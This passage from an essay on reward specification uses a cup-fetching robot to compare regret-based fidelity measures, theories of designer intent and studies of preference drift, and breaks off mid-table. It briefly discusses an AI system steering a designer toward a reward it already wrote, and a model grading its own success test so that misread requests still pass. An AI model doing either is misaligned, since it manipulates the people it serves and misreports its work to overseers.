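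A language model can supply many of the missing bits, because its training data contain information about what people want. The bound also depends on the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. The cup example violates this assumption, because one fact about vases determines the value of every outcome in which a vase breaks.

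Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes that share the same value. They argue that this barely helps in realistic settings, because a group may be as hard to reach as a single outcome. But it helps a lot with the cup robot, which can reach the group "cup delivered, nothing broken" in almost any room, so p is close to 1 and the bound falls to about 2 bits. How worrying the result is therefore depends on how far a few general facts about a person's values extend to the situations a powerful system could create.

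Both papers suggest limiting the system's effects or abilities and updating the reward as the system works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the reward values the stated attributes correctly and all unmentioned attributes stay constant, any gain in the stated reward is a real gain. Holding those attributes constant would rule out route A, but the robot has to know which attributes there are.

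### Who draws the boundary?

One objection to the admissible set is that somebody has to decide what belongs in it, and a single debatable reading of the instruction can change which option is best. Suppose an evaluator adds R4, which is R3 with a penalty of 10 instead of 4 for passing close to the person. B's regret under R4 is 8, so its worst-case regret rises from 2 to 8, the same as staying put, and C becomes the best choice.

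Using a single reference still requires this decision, because it is a set with one member. The measures differ in how much the boundary affects them. Adding R4 leaves the lowest regrets unchanged, so D is still the only trajectory that no reading supports. Expected regret changes gradually with R4's probability. If the other three readings share the rest equally, B stays ahead of C until R4's probability reaches nearly 8%. An evaluator who is unsure about R4 can give it a small weight, which worst-case regret doesn't allow.

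Another objection is that worst-case scoring rewards excessive caution, since a robot that does nothing can't break anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this for a robot that may sacrifice an unmentioned attribute however inefficiently. The best guaranteed gain is then zero, achieved by switching the robot off immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise concede that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

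However, these results concern worst-case *return* or utility, whereas regret also counts what the designer loses through inaction. D has the highest worst-case regret in the table, at 8. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) recounts that researchers proposed minimax regret to find robust policies that aren't too conservative. In the cup example, route C has the best worst-case return, at 5 points, but the less cautious B has the lowest worst-case regret.

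Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss another flaw in worst-case return, which is that adding a constant to one reward can change which trajectory scores best. Subtracting 10 points from every trajectory under R1 leaves R1's ranking of the trajectories unchanged, but route A then has the best worst-case return. Regret avoids this problem because it compares each trajectory with the best one under the same reading. The Lavaland experiments needed a reference point for the same reason, and the robot's average behaviour in training worked best in the team's preliminary tests.

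Doing nothing can still be the best choice under minimax regret. Suppose there are only two routes, and each reading of the instruction makes a different route worth 5 points and the other −20. Taking either route risks a regret of 25, while staying put, which scores 0, risks only 5. Caution seems right here, and a robot that can ask the designer a question should do so before it moves.

The last objection is that a wide enough set makes nearly everything faithful. This is true if fidelity is judged by membership or by regret under the most favourable reading, since adding readings can never make either test harder to pass. An evaluator could excuse even D by admitting a reading in which any movement near people is unacceptable. But adding readings can never lower worst-case regret, so reporting both the lowest and highest regret makes it harder to use a wide set to make a reward look faithful.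 The ranges are 0 to 5 for A, 0 to 2 for B, 0 to 3 for C and 5 to 8 for D. If the set grows until every trajectory has a low minimum and a high maximum, the instruction is too vague for anyone to call a reward faithful to it with much confidence.

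## Did the designer have a fixed intent?

When several rewards fit an instruction, the evaluator may lack information about what the designer wanted, and more evidence would narrow the set. But if the designer never decided what they wanted in the cases where those rewards differ, more evidence can't identify one of them as the intended reward.

Methods that infer a reward from evidence assume that the designer had a fixed intent. The probabilities that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate describe the robot's uncertainty about the true reward, not any uncertainty their designer, Alice, has about what she wants. Later work on combining several written rewards, or on inferring preferences from the state of a room, makes the same assumption.

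In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer named Alice never considers that her robot might encounter lava. They still write that the reward she *intended* would penalise driving through it. They compare the robot to a listener who hears "some of the apples are red" and infers that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. But that listener infers something the speaker had in mind, whereas Alice had no intention about lava for the robot to infer.

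The assumption is easy to accept for lava, since almost any designer would want the robot to avoid it, but harder to accept for a designer who never thought about how close the cup robot may pass to a person. If this designer does care about the vase, the robot should take route B when the penalty for closeness is below 2 points and route C when it is above 2. But it isn't obvious that anything about the designer determines the size of that penalty.

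### Meaning something without thinking of it

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) discusses an instruction much like the one about the cup. Someone tells him, "Show the children a game." He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that they didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the person must have thought of dice and ruled them out when giving the order. The objection is surely fair even if the person never thought of gambling.

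This partly supports the assumption of a true reward, because it means an instruction can exclude things nobody thought of. The designer can complain about the broken vase without having considered vases beforehand.

But Wittgenstein also rejects the idea that the speaker had a complete specification in mind all along. He writes that he could not accept a sharp boundary somebody else drew around the word "game" as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he hadn't wanted to draw one. In his view, people don't know where the boundary runs because nobody has drawn it, so he doesn't regard this as ignorance.

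One of his examples is the order "Stand roughly there", said while pointing. The order is perfectly usable, although the speaker has drawn no line on the ground. A reward function for this order would need a line, or at least a formula for how the reward falls off with distance, and many formulas would do equally well.

Wittgenstein compares this to making a sharp copy of a blurred picture. If the picture shows a blurred red rectangle, several sharp rectangles would be good copies. If the colours run into each other without any outline, a circle or a heart would be as good as a rectangle, and no copy is right. The cup example has parts of both kinds. The intent to get the cup onto the table and spare the vase is clear enough, but the intent about the distance to the person may be too vague for any precise version to be right.

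### When an aim meets a new case

In the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains why such gaps are unavoidable. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and partly for that reason, they also have what he calls a "relative indeterminacy of aim".

His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Its makers have cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and have decided that peace and quiet justifies keeping these out. Then a child turns up with an electric toy car. The rule's makers haven't decided whether quiet matters more than the child's fun, because the question never came up. When they decide, they make their aim more definite and, in passing, settle whether a toy car counts as a vehicle.

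The word "vehicle" is vague, but more precise vocabulary wouldn't have helped the rule's makers express a decision they hadn't made.

*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts the 1958 debate between Hart and Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review*. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by uncertain ones, while Fuller insisted that a rule's language alone never determines the outcome. Nobody would want the robot to deliver the cup to a table that is on fire, even though "Bring the cup to the table" looks clear. One has to know what an instruction is for to understand even the clear part of it. But knowing the purpose doesn't settle how far the robot should stay from the person, since the cup arrives by either route.

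Some unforeseen cases are not open in this way. Hart points out that the law can ban killing in advance because very few circumstances change how much people mind it. For negligence, the law requires only reasonable care, because how much care is worth taking depends on what people must give up to take it. A driver who stops to look before crossing a road usually gives up very little, but the delay could kill a passenger who is bleeding to death.

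Lava is like killing in that almost nothing could make Alice glad her robot drove into it, so it is reasonable to say her aim covered lava all along. Keeping away from the person in the room is more like reasonable care. Four extra steps seem worth taking if that person is a toddler, but silly if it is an adult who has just stepped aside to let the robot through. The lava example therefore makes the assumption of a fixed intent look safer than it is.

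Hart also warns against fixing a rule's meaning so rigidly that it decides future cases "in the dark". A legislature can avoid this by using a word like "reasonable" and leaving the details to the courts. Reward code has to return a score whenever it runs, so its designer can't leave the details to be decided later.

Someone who believes in a fixed intent could reply that the designer already has a general exchange rate between other people's comfort and saved time, and would only have to calculate the answer for the new case. Whether people have such exchange rates is an empirical question, and psychologists have tested a version of it with bets.

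### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used two methods to find out which of two bets a person values more. If people have a stable value for each bet, both methods should give the same answer.

Each pair consisted of a safe bet and a long shot with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

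In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time. They had to imagine that they owned a ticket to play each bet and name the lowest price at which they would sell it. They didn't actually play any of the bets. These are the combined results for six pairs:

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot | Total |
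|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% | 49.0% |
| Total | 11.6% | 88.4% | 100% |

When students chose the safe bet, they later put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 did so in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Careless answers don't explain this well. If each student had one underlying value for each bet and sometimes slipped, students should have priced the safe bet higher about as often as they chose it. Instead, they chose it half the time but priced it higher in only 12% of comparisons. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the strength of their preference for the safe bet at 3.10 on average when their prices contradicted their choice, and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

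Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people price a bet. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so a large prize raises the price. A choice between two bets has no such natural starting point.

A smaller experiment with 14 students used real money and a procedure that made it in each student's interest to name an honest price. The students made every decision three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last one. Even so, in 56% of the cases where a student chose the safe bet, the student put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic's follow-up in Las Vegas, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals for bets that lose money on average.

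The bets in each pair were about equally good. The method of asking would hardly matter in a choice between winning $4 and winning $400, so this result doesn't show that people have no preferences. But routes B and C may also be about equally good to a designer who has never compared them. Suppose this designer sees both routes on video and picks C, which implies a closeness penalty of more than 2 points. The same designer, when asked how many extra steps it is worth taking to stay clear of the person, says two. At half a point per step, that implies a penalty of 1 point, which favours B. These hypothetical answers conflict in the same way as the students' choices and prices.

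### What the designer would have said

Several definitions of fidelity don't assume that the designer had thought about everything. They all give the same result for the vase, which nearly any designer would want to protect, so the distance to the person is a better case for comparing them.

On the *dispositional view*, the designer's intent consists of the answers they would have given if asked at the time. Wittgenstein discusses a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2 and later claims to have known all along that 1002 comes after 1000. The teacher never thought about that step. The claim means something like "if someone had asked me then, I would have said 1002". Wittgenstein doesn't doubt this, and compares it to saying that one would have jumped in if somebody had fallen into the water.

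A reward is then faithful if its ranking of the trajectories matches those answers. This definition works well for the dice and the lava, because the designer would have answered immediately and given the same answer however the question was worded.

For the distance, the view works only if the designer would have given a consistent answer. If they would have said "keep well clear" to any version of the question, R3 is more faithful than R2. If they would have said "I don't mind", both are acceptable. If they really didn't know, the view can't settle which is more faithful. And a designer who would have picked C on video but accepted only two extra steps has two conflicting dispositions. An evaluator could decide to count the choice between videos and ignore the number of steps, but both answers express the designer's dispositions, so the reason for favoring one would have to come from something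 else.

It is also difficult to check what the designer would have said. The relevant answer is the one they would have given when they gave the instruction, but by the time anyone asks, they may have watched the robot and changed their mind.

### What the designer would endorse on reflection

The *idealised view* replaces the designer's first answer with the one they would endorse after learning the relevant facts and thinking it through. A faithful reward ranks the trajectories as the designer would then. This view can handle conflicting answers, because a designer who sees that two steps and route C are incompatible can revise one of those answers.

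The betting experiments are weak evidence on how much reflection helps. When subjects chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time in the first experiment and 56% of the time in the one with careful instructions and real money. However, the second figure comes from only 14 students, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers to the same question, not of the conflict between their choices and prices.

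Reflection may also have more than one possible result. If Hart is right, a designer who thinks about a new case makes a decision rather than discovering one already made. A designer who first hears that the person in the room startles easily might settle on route C and stay with it, but the same designer might settle on B after first getting lukewarm coffee for a week, and defend that choice just as sensibly. If the order of experiences matters, the idealised view gives several answers, and its supporters have to say which order counts.

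Reflection could also lead the designer away from the instruction. They might conclude that they should drink less coffee and fetch their own cups. A robot that stayed where it was would fit that conclusion, but it would not be faithful to "Bring the cup to the table." The view is more plausible if the designer reflects only on how the robot should carry out the task.

### What shared norms would fill in

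Contracts, like instructions, leave things unspecified. The parties can't foresee everything that might happen, and a contract that covered every possibility would never be finished. Economists call contracts with these gaps *incomplete contracts*. They still work because law and custom supply *implied terms* for the points the parties left out.

The *contractual view* applies this to AI systems. A reward is faithful if it follows the instruction where the instruction is clear and fills the gaps as the surrounding culture and law would. To write such a reward, a system has to learn how people use many shared expectations to interpret a short agreement, but it doesn't have to reconstruct a decision in the designer's mind.

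Wittgenstein describes the intention to play chess in a similar way. Someone who says "Let's play a game of chess" means a game with all its rules, though they aren't thinking of them. Their words are linked to the rules by the written rules, the way people teach the game and everyday play.

We can tell from shared norms that the vase should not be broken, without consulting the designer, because people generally expect whoever fetches a cup not to break things on the way. Shared norms can also cover the comfort of the person in the room, who may not be the designer. On the dispositional and idealised views, that person's comfort matters only if the designer cares about it.

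Norms are less helpful with the exact distance. Custom presumably rules out brushing past somebody with a hot drink, but that may not settle the choice between B and C. A distance that is normal in a busy kitchen could be alarming in a hospital ward, so the view may give several answers. For household robots it may give none, because people have had little time to develop customs for them. The law often provides only a standard such as reasonable care, and a court has to decide what that requires in a particular case.

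Hart describes another legal technique that could help. A legislature can require "safe systems of work" and let a specialised body write specific rules for each industry. Similarly, a hospital could set a minimum distance for its delivery robots. The reward would then have a definite standard, though it would come from the hospital rather than from the nurse who asked for the cup.

The designer might also disagree with the norm. If custom favours C but the designer would have preferred B, then R3 is faithful to the implied terms but not to the designer. Contract law lets parties override many implied terms by saying so in advance. It seems fair to expect this of a company with lawyers, but less fair to expect it of someone giving a kitchen robot a six-word instruction.

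### Standards for the robot's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also appeals to norms, but begins with a critique of preferences. In this account, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a stated preference is evidence about those values, not the final standard. If the designer picks route C, that suggests they care about the other person's comfort, which would also be a reason for the robot to slow down near people.

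They propose that an AI system with a narrow job should meet standards that fit the job, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. A reward for the cup robot would then be faithful if it led the robot to behave as a good household helper should. This gives no answer for the distance until people agree on the standards, and it could give several answers afterwards, since a good waiter and a good nurse carry cups differently.

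Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single number can always represent what people value. Preferences may be *incomplete*, which means that neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good either. One way to represent this is to give an option a range of values. Suppose the designer's values are compatible with any closeness penalty from 0 to 4. If breaking the vase costs 6, the trajectories are worth:

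| Trajectory | Value |
|---|---|
| A (breaks the vase) | 2 |
| B (passes close to the person) | 3 to 7 |
| C (keeps clear of both) | 5 |
| D (stays put) | 0 |

B and C are better than A and D whatever the penalty is, but neither B nor C is definitely better than the other. A reward that sends the robot along A is therefore unfaithful, while R2 and R3 both pass.

A single reward with the penalty set to exactly 2 doesn't express the same thing, even though it makes B and C worth 5 points each. Under that reward, a shortcut that saves one step on route C would raise its value to 5.5 and make it better than B. A designer who has no view on the distance probably still wouldn't choose between them after so small a change, and 5.5 still lies between 3 and 7.

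The usual model of human choice in reward learning, *Boltzmann rationality*, can't represent this kind of indecision. Like the formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for designers, it makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β · expected utility). If a designer picks B and C half the time each, the model implies that the two are equally good. With β at 1, saving a step on C should then raise the share of choices for C to 62%. If the share stays near one half, the designer may not have decided how much the distance matters, but under the model this looks like evidence for a smaller β, meaning a less reliable designer.

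Ranges don't determine which way the robot should go, and the reward code still needs some penalty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other. Fetching a cup is probably such a task, but only once the designer has made the trade-off.

### Preferences that form in the interaction

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, depart furthest from the idea of a fixed intent. They argue that people form preferences by interacting with their surroundings, including AI systems, and that asking people what they want influences the answer. They cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and that this happens mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. The designer's preference about the distance is weak at best.

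On this view, the designer has no preference about B and C before the interaction, and the one they have afterwards depends on how it went. A video of route B filmed from the ceiling shows a robot passing someone without incident, but the same route might look alarming when filmed from the eye level of a seated person. Either video could leave the designer with a sincere preference and a reward that matches it.

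If evaluators only check for this match, a system could score well by steering the designer towards the reward it had already written. Kanwal and Tran therefore want to judge how preferences develop under an AI system's influence. For example, people's values should remain coherent and well informed, and people should endorse them on reflection and be safe from manipulation. A reward would then be faithful if it matched a preference the designer formed in an acceptable way.

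These conditions would rule out hiding the alarming video, but two honest presentations could still lead the designer to different preferences. Kanwal and Tran also describe preferences as having several layers, which can conflict. For example, wanting coffee now favours route B, while wanting to be a considerate person favours C. An evaluator who took this view would need a record of the whole exchange, because the reward code doesn't show how the designer came to approve it.

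## Do people's criteria change when they see the results?

If designers form some of their wishes while watching a robot, researchers should be able to observe it happening. The best-known evidence comes from software developers deciding what counts as a good answer from a language model. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers do this and saw their standards shift as they graded. The researchers used the term *criteria drift* for the way looking at outputs changes the standards people judge them by.

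### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

Developers often test hundreds of language model outputs with automatic checks, some of which are short programs and others questions put to another language model. Like reward code, a check turns somebody's wishes into a rule that scores results. Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen to help developers write these checks. GPT-4 proposes criteria in plain language, such as a word limit, and the developer edits the list. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion while the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the candidates that agree best with those marks.

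The nine participants had all built products or services on language models. Each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The researchers supplied a task in which GPT-3.5 extracted up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in one sentence. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags as entities.

Five participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants began by rejecting any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some answers listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", wondered whether that should count as extracting a hashtag, and said, "I think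 it's hard to know until you see it."

Two other participants answered the hashtag question differently. One didn't want Nike listed at all, while the other wanted it listed without the # symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second participant. More grading would not have helped the first, because all the candidate checks had the same fault.

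Shankar and colleagues describe the situation as a catch-22. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Two participants graded five to ten outputs before choosing any criteria, one of them because this seemed to take the least thought. Both found this useful, but people who graded first still refined their criteria later and went back to change earlier grades. One participant twice graded an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades. Treating those grades as correct would mean judging the checks by a standard the participant no longer held.

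The paper concludes that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people judge outputs, and that more time probably wouldn't settle them. A study of nine people in short sessions can't establish a claim that strong. Most of the participants also worked from a prompt somebody else had written, so they had little reason to arrive with firm standards. But the study is good evidence that criteria drift happens, even among experienced people doing a fairly simple task.

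Adding a criterion affects a reward differently from relaxing one. A designer who sees the cup robot pass close to somebody and then asks for a penalty has moved from R2 to R3, filling a gap that the instruction left open. If the designer instead sees the robot break the vase in most of its runs and decides that an occasional broken vase is acceptable, they have adjusted the standard to suit the robot. Both changes are criteria drift, but a reward that follows the relaxed standard may just give the designer less of what they originally wanted.

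### A change of mind or a reaction to the examples?

Some later work assumes criteria drift without testing it again. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool for steering how language models score things, and cites criteria drift as a description of how people work in practice. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), however, collected new data for *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. They also included five language models.

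Participants read a request to a language model, such as one for dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers and refined their criteria or added new ones. Each participant did this for three requests.

All the groups wrote roughly as many criteria after seeing the answers as before, but often about different things. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before seeing any answers, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. Their criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from an average of 2.6 to 0.6. They may still have cared about follow-up questions but seen no need to repeat criteria they had already written down.

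Some additions probably didn't involve a change of mind. One dietitian, whose criteria also ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, added paleo diets and carb cycling to the list after an answer recommended them. The dietitian would very likely have objected to those diets beforehand if asked about them. On the dispositional view, the objection was part of the original intent, and the answer only revealed it.

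Other additions copied the answers closely. After one answer opened by saying that a food product was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian wrote that an answer should say right away whether the product is an ideal choice. The three groups' criteria also became more alike, since everyone was now writing about features of the same answers. The language models followed the answers most closely, mostly turning what they contained into criteria, whereas people also wrote criteria about what was missing or wrong.

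Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether they observed real drift or *overfitting*, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They can't tell from this experiment, because everyone saw the same three answers to each request and no comparison group spent the extra time thinking without seeing any. The researchers also asked participants to note what they liked and disliked and to refine or add criteria, which probably encouraged additions.

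Showing different answers to different people would help reveal whether their criteria depend on the sample. If only the dietitians who see a verdict in the first line ask for one, that criterion does. It could still be sincere, because people can discover that they want a good feature by seeing it. But the same designer may ask the cup robot to keep its distance after watching only route B, or to hurry up after watching only route C. A reward based on either request would reflect the choice of video as well as the designer's wishes.

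### A new reward after every remark

Eureka and Text2Reward assume that a person's comments all serve one fixed goal. Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, in *ROSETTA*, drop this assumption. At each step t, their system looks for the reward Rₜ that maximises

Fₜ(A(Rₜ))

A(Rₜ) is again the policy that training on the reward produces, and Fₜ is the person's satisfaction with that policy. The benchmark supplied Eureka's F, which stayed the same throughout the search, but Fₜ is unknown and can change at every step. The system therefore tries to satisfy each remark immediately instead of using several remarks to approach a single goal.

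A sequence starts with a robot arm that has already learned a task in simulation. An annotator, hired through the freelance site Upwork, watches a video and comments in everyday language. GPT-4o uses the video and earlier comments to identify what the new comment refers to, then plans a reward in stages. o1-mini writes the code and revises it in response to a series of review questions, producing several versions. The system trains policies on some of these versions, and the annotator picks the best video, rates it and makes the next comment.

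Srivastava and colleagues ran 35 sequences of two to four remarks, 116 in total, on tasks involving balls, cubes, fruit and a drawer. One annotator asked the robot to go slower because its speed was stressful to watch, a reaction that is hard to predict before watching. ROSETTA did about as well as single rounds of Eureka and Text2Reward when a remark corrected the robot's performance of the same task, but much better when a remark changed the task.

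The evaluation has three separate measures:

| Measure | Who or what judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | the annotator, comparing the new video with the previous one | more satisfied after 86% of remarks |
| Match between words and code | robotics experts reading the remark, the plan and the code | average score of 78% |
| Success rate | the success test in the generated code | average of 87% |

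The 78% is not the share of programs that matched the remark, but the product of three ratings, for interpreting the remark, planning the reward and writing the code. It excludes remarks that the experts found difficult to interpret, for which a good match is hardest to define.

The success rate has a more serious limitation, because the same model writes both the reward and the test for success. If it misinterprets the remark, the robot can do the wrong thing and still pass. When annotators phrased a request unusually, the system sometimes ignored most of it and returned the previous reward almost unchanged. The success rate was good even though the robot's behaviour didn't reflect the request. When the team removed the step that interprets remarks, success rates stayed high while satisfaction fell.

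People's choices also differed from the ranking by success rate. Only 66% of the policies annotators chose had the highest success rate among the options, and 27% succeeded less than half the time.

In one case, an annotator wanted the robot to push the ball on the table next to the bin rather than pick it up and place it. The policies with high success rates picked it up and placed it. The annotator instead chose a policy with a success rate of zero, which pushed the ball gently towards the bin but didn't get it there.

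The mismatch came from the reward code. The model had turned "next to the bin" into one exact target point, which was hard to reach by pushing. It had also included a penalty for opening the gripper, but the bonus for success was larger, so the arm got more reward by grasping the ball. Srivastava and colleagues note that the annotator cared more about the push than the position and that the wording didn't make this clear. But the instruction did include a push, so the policies that picked up the ball didn't follow it either. It didn't specify which part to give up if the robot couldn't manage both, and the annotator may not have known which until seeing the videos.

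### How far did the procedure invite new wishes?

In the longest example in *ROSETTA*, the annotator seems to discover what they want by watching the robot. The robot began by pushing a ball to a target. The annotator first asked it to push the ball as far to the right as it could, and the result scored 87.5 for satisfaction, on a scale where 50 is neutral. The annotator then asked to see the best spinning motion the robot could manage (75). After the ball rolled in a big circle, the annotator suggested that the robot could use its gripper to "just rotate the ball" (50). Finally, the annotator told the robot to stop pushing the ball to the goal and spin it in place by twisting the gripper on top. The robot did this slowly, and the result scored 100.

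But the system's notes suggest that some of these remarks repeated an earlier wish. When the annotator asked for a spinning motion, the system recorded the goal as pushing the ball to the goal position with a spin, although that remark didn't mention a goal position. When the annotator suggested just rotating the ball, the system recorded that the robot should rotate the ball towards the goal. The annotator may already have wanted the ball to spin in place. If so, the last remark corrected a misreading, and the annotator changed their mind less often than the four remarks suggest.

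The instructions also asked annotators for new requests. The form required feedback on every video, so annotators who were happy with the robot still had to write something. It encouraged them to "be creative" even if the task wasn't interesting, and suggested asking for a different order or location. The 116 remarks are therefore a reasonable test of whether a system can follow changing requests, but they can't show how often designers change their minds unprompted.

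For technical reasons, the instructions also ruled out requests for behaviour that depended on what had happened earlier, such as pausing above the ball before continuing down. Annotators were supposed to avoid asking for several goals at once too, though according to Srivastava and colleagues few would have done so anyway, because they quickly recognised that this was unrealistic. They were adjusting their requests to what the robot could do, much as two of the developers relaxed their rule about proper nouns to suit GPT-3.5. The 86% satisfaction rate applies to these adjusted requests.

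### Faithful to which moment?

If a designer's standards can change, a fidelity score has to specify when the standards it uses were held. Fidelity to the *first instruction* compares the reward with what the designer wanted before seeing any results. Fidelity to the *latest wishes* compares the reward with what the designer meant by their most recent remark when they made it. Fidelity to the *final judgement* compares the reward with the designer's view after watching everything.

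Suppose the cup robot's designer cares about the vase from the start but hasn't thought about the person, so R2 describes their initial standard. The robot takes route B, and the designer, alarmed at how close it passes to the person, says, "Keep well clear of people." R3 describes this wish, and a robot trained on R3 takes route C. The designer then watches the robot spend ten steps on a simple delivery and decides that passing close wasn't so bad. They still mind a little, so their final standard has a closeness penalty of 1 point instead of 4. Under that standard, A is worth 2 points, B 6 and C 5.

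The regret of each reward depends on which of the designer's standards the evaluator uses:

| Reward | Route | First instruction | Latest wishes | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| R2 | B | **0** | 2 | **0** |
| R3 | C | 2 | **0** | 1 |

R3 ranks first of the three rewards by the designer's latest wishes and second by the other two standards, though its code is the same in every column. R1 ranks last by all three standards, so the date of the wishes matters less for a reward that ignores something the designer cared about throughout.

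The column for the first instruction is the most debatable, because it is computed as if a designer who had no view on closeness wanted a penalty of exactly zero. If the evaluator instead uses the admissible set and accepts R2 and R3 as readings of the first instruction, routes B and C each have zero regret under one of them. In the later remark, the designer is then choosing between acceptable readings, and R2 was not a mistake when the system wrote it.

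*ROSETTA*'s questionnaire separates some of these standards. It asks whether the robot incorporated the annotator's remark, which concerns their latest wishes, and how satisfied they are overall "regardless of your feedback", which is closer to a final judgement. It also asks whether the robot changed anything the annotator hadn't requested, and how they feel about any such change. The 86%, however, comes from asking whether the annotator is more satisfied than with the previous video. Annotators answer this after watching the new video, which may have changed what they want. So Fₜ can be low even when the code does exactly what the annotator last asked for.

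Final satisfaction is the natural measure for somebody who has to live with the robot. But it can favor a system that lowers people's expectations, as when the designer gets used to broken vases. It also depends on which results the designer saw. A fairer evaluation would record the designer's standards before the first video and again at the end, and score the reward function against both. If the scores differ, the designer's remarks in between can show whether they noticed something new, gave up on something or were repeating a request that the system had misread.

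### Asking again without new results

People also give different answers when nothing relevant has changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured this with 63 researchers at Duke University, who rated seven research ideas in each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. In each round, six ideas came from an AI system. The seventh was the same human-written idea both times, though nobody told the researchers it would return.

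The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the rise may be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Individual ratings were much less steady than the average. Their test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everybody gave the same rating twice. A person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the team could be confident that their view had changed. However, the relative importance of originality, clarity and the other criteria stayed stable.

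Most of this variation had no clear direction, so "drift" is too strong a word for it. This matters for reward design because a designer may rate route B at 6 on Monday and at 4 on Friday, after watching a new video, without having changed their standards or been influenced by the video.

Zhang and colleagues show how this can affect a system that learns from ratings. They used the first round of ratings to tune how their AI system selects ideas, then used the system to choose ideas for the second round. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for how each person's rating changed on an idea repeated in both rounds. That correction relies on a single idea, and the average change in its rating was uncertain, so the correction could have hidden a small real improvement.

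The researchers also read new AI-written ideas in the second round, which could have affected how they rated the old one. A cleaner test would ask some people again without showing them anything new. Suppose 200 designers read descriptions of routes B and C and choose one. A week later, 100 of them read the same descriptions and choose again, while the other 100 first watch videos of both routes. The results might look like this:

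| Before the second choice | Switched from B to C | Switched from C to B | Net movement towards C |
|---|---|---|---|
| same descriptions only | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| videos as well | 35 | 5 | 30 |

The videos' effect is the net movement of 30 people towards C. The videos can't be credited with all 40 changes of mind, because 20 out of 100 people in the comparison group switched without seeing any videos, and those switches cancelled out. If both groups had moved by a net 30 towards C, the cause would have been something other than the videos, such as having a week to think.

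Asking the viewers again a month later, without replaying the videos, would show whether the effect lasts. If most of them still choose C, the designer has a good reason to replace R2 with R3. If they go back to B, a reward rewritten right after the videos would have been based on a temporary reaction.

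## Which clarifying questions improve the reward?

A system can ask the designer about a detail the instruction leaves unspecified before it trains the robot, instead of waiting for the designer to react to a video. But even "Bring the cup to the table" leaves dozens of details unspecified, and few people would put up with that many questions, so the system has to choose which ones to ask.

### What a question is worth

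An answer helps only if it could change what the robot does. The value of a question q is therefore the expected fall in regret minus the cost of asking:

V(q) = min E[regret] − E[ min E[regret | answer] ] − c

Each min picks the route with the lowest expected regret. The first term is the expected regret if the robot sets off without asking. The second averages over the answers the designer might give, with the robot choosing its route after hearing each one. The penalty c accounts for the designer's time and patience, in the same points as the reward.

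Suppose R1, R2 and R3 are equally likely. Without any questions, B is the best route, with an expected regret of 1. If the system asks whether the vase matters, a "no" leaves only R1, so the robot takes A and the regret is 0. A "yes" leaves R2 and R3, and both B and C have an expected regret of 1. A "yes" has probability 2/3, so asking this question lowers the expected regret from 1 to 2/3.

If the system instead asks whether to keep well clear of the person, a "yes" leaves only R3, and route C has no regret. A "no" leaves R1 and R2, and route B has an expected regret of 0.5. Overall, this question lowers the expected regret to 1/3.

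| Questions asked | Expected regret afterwards | Fall in regret | Fall minus cost, at 0.5 per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
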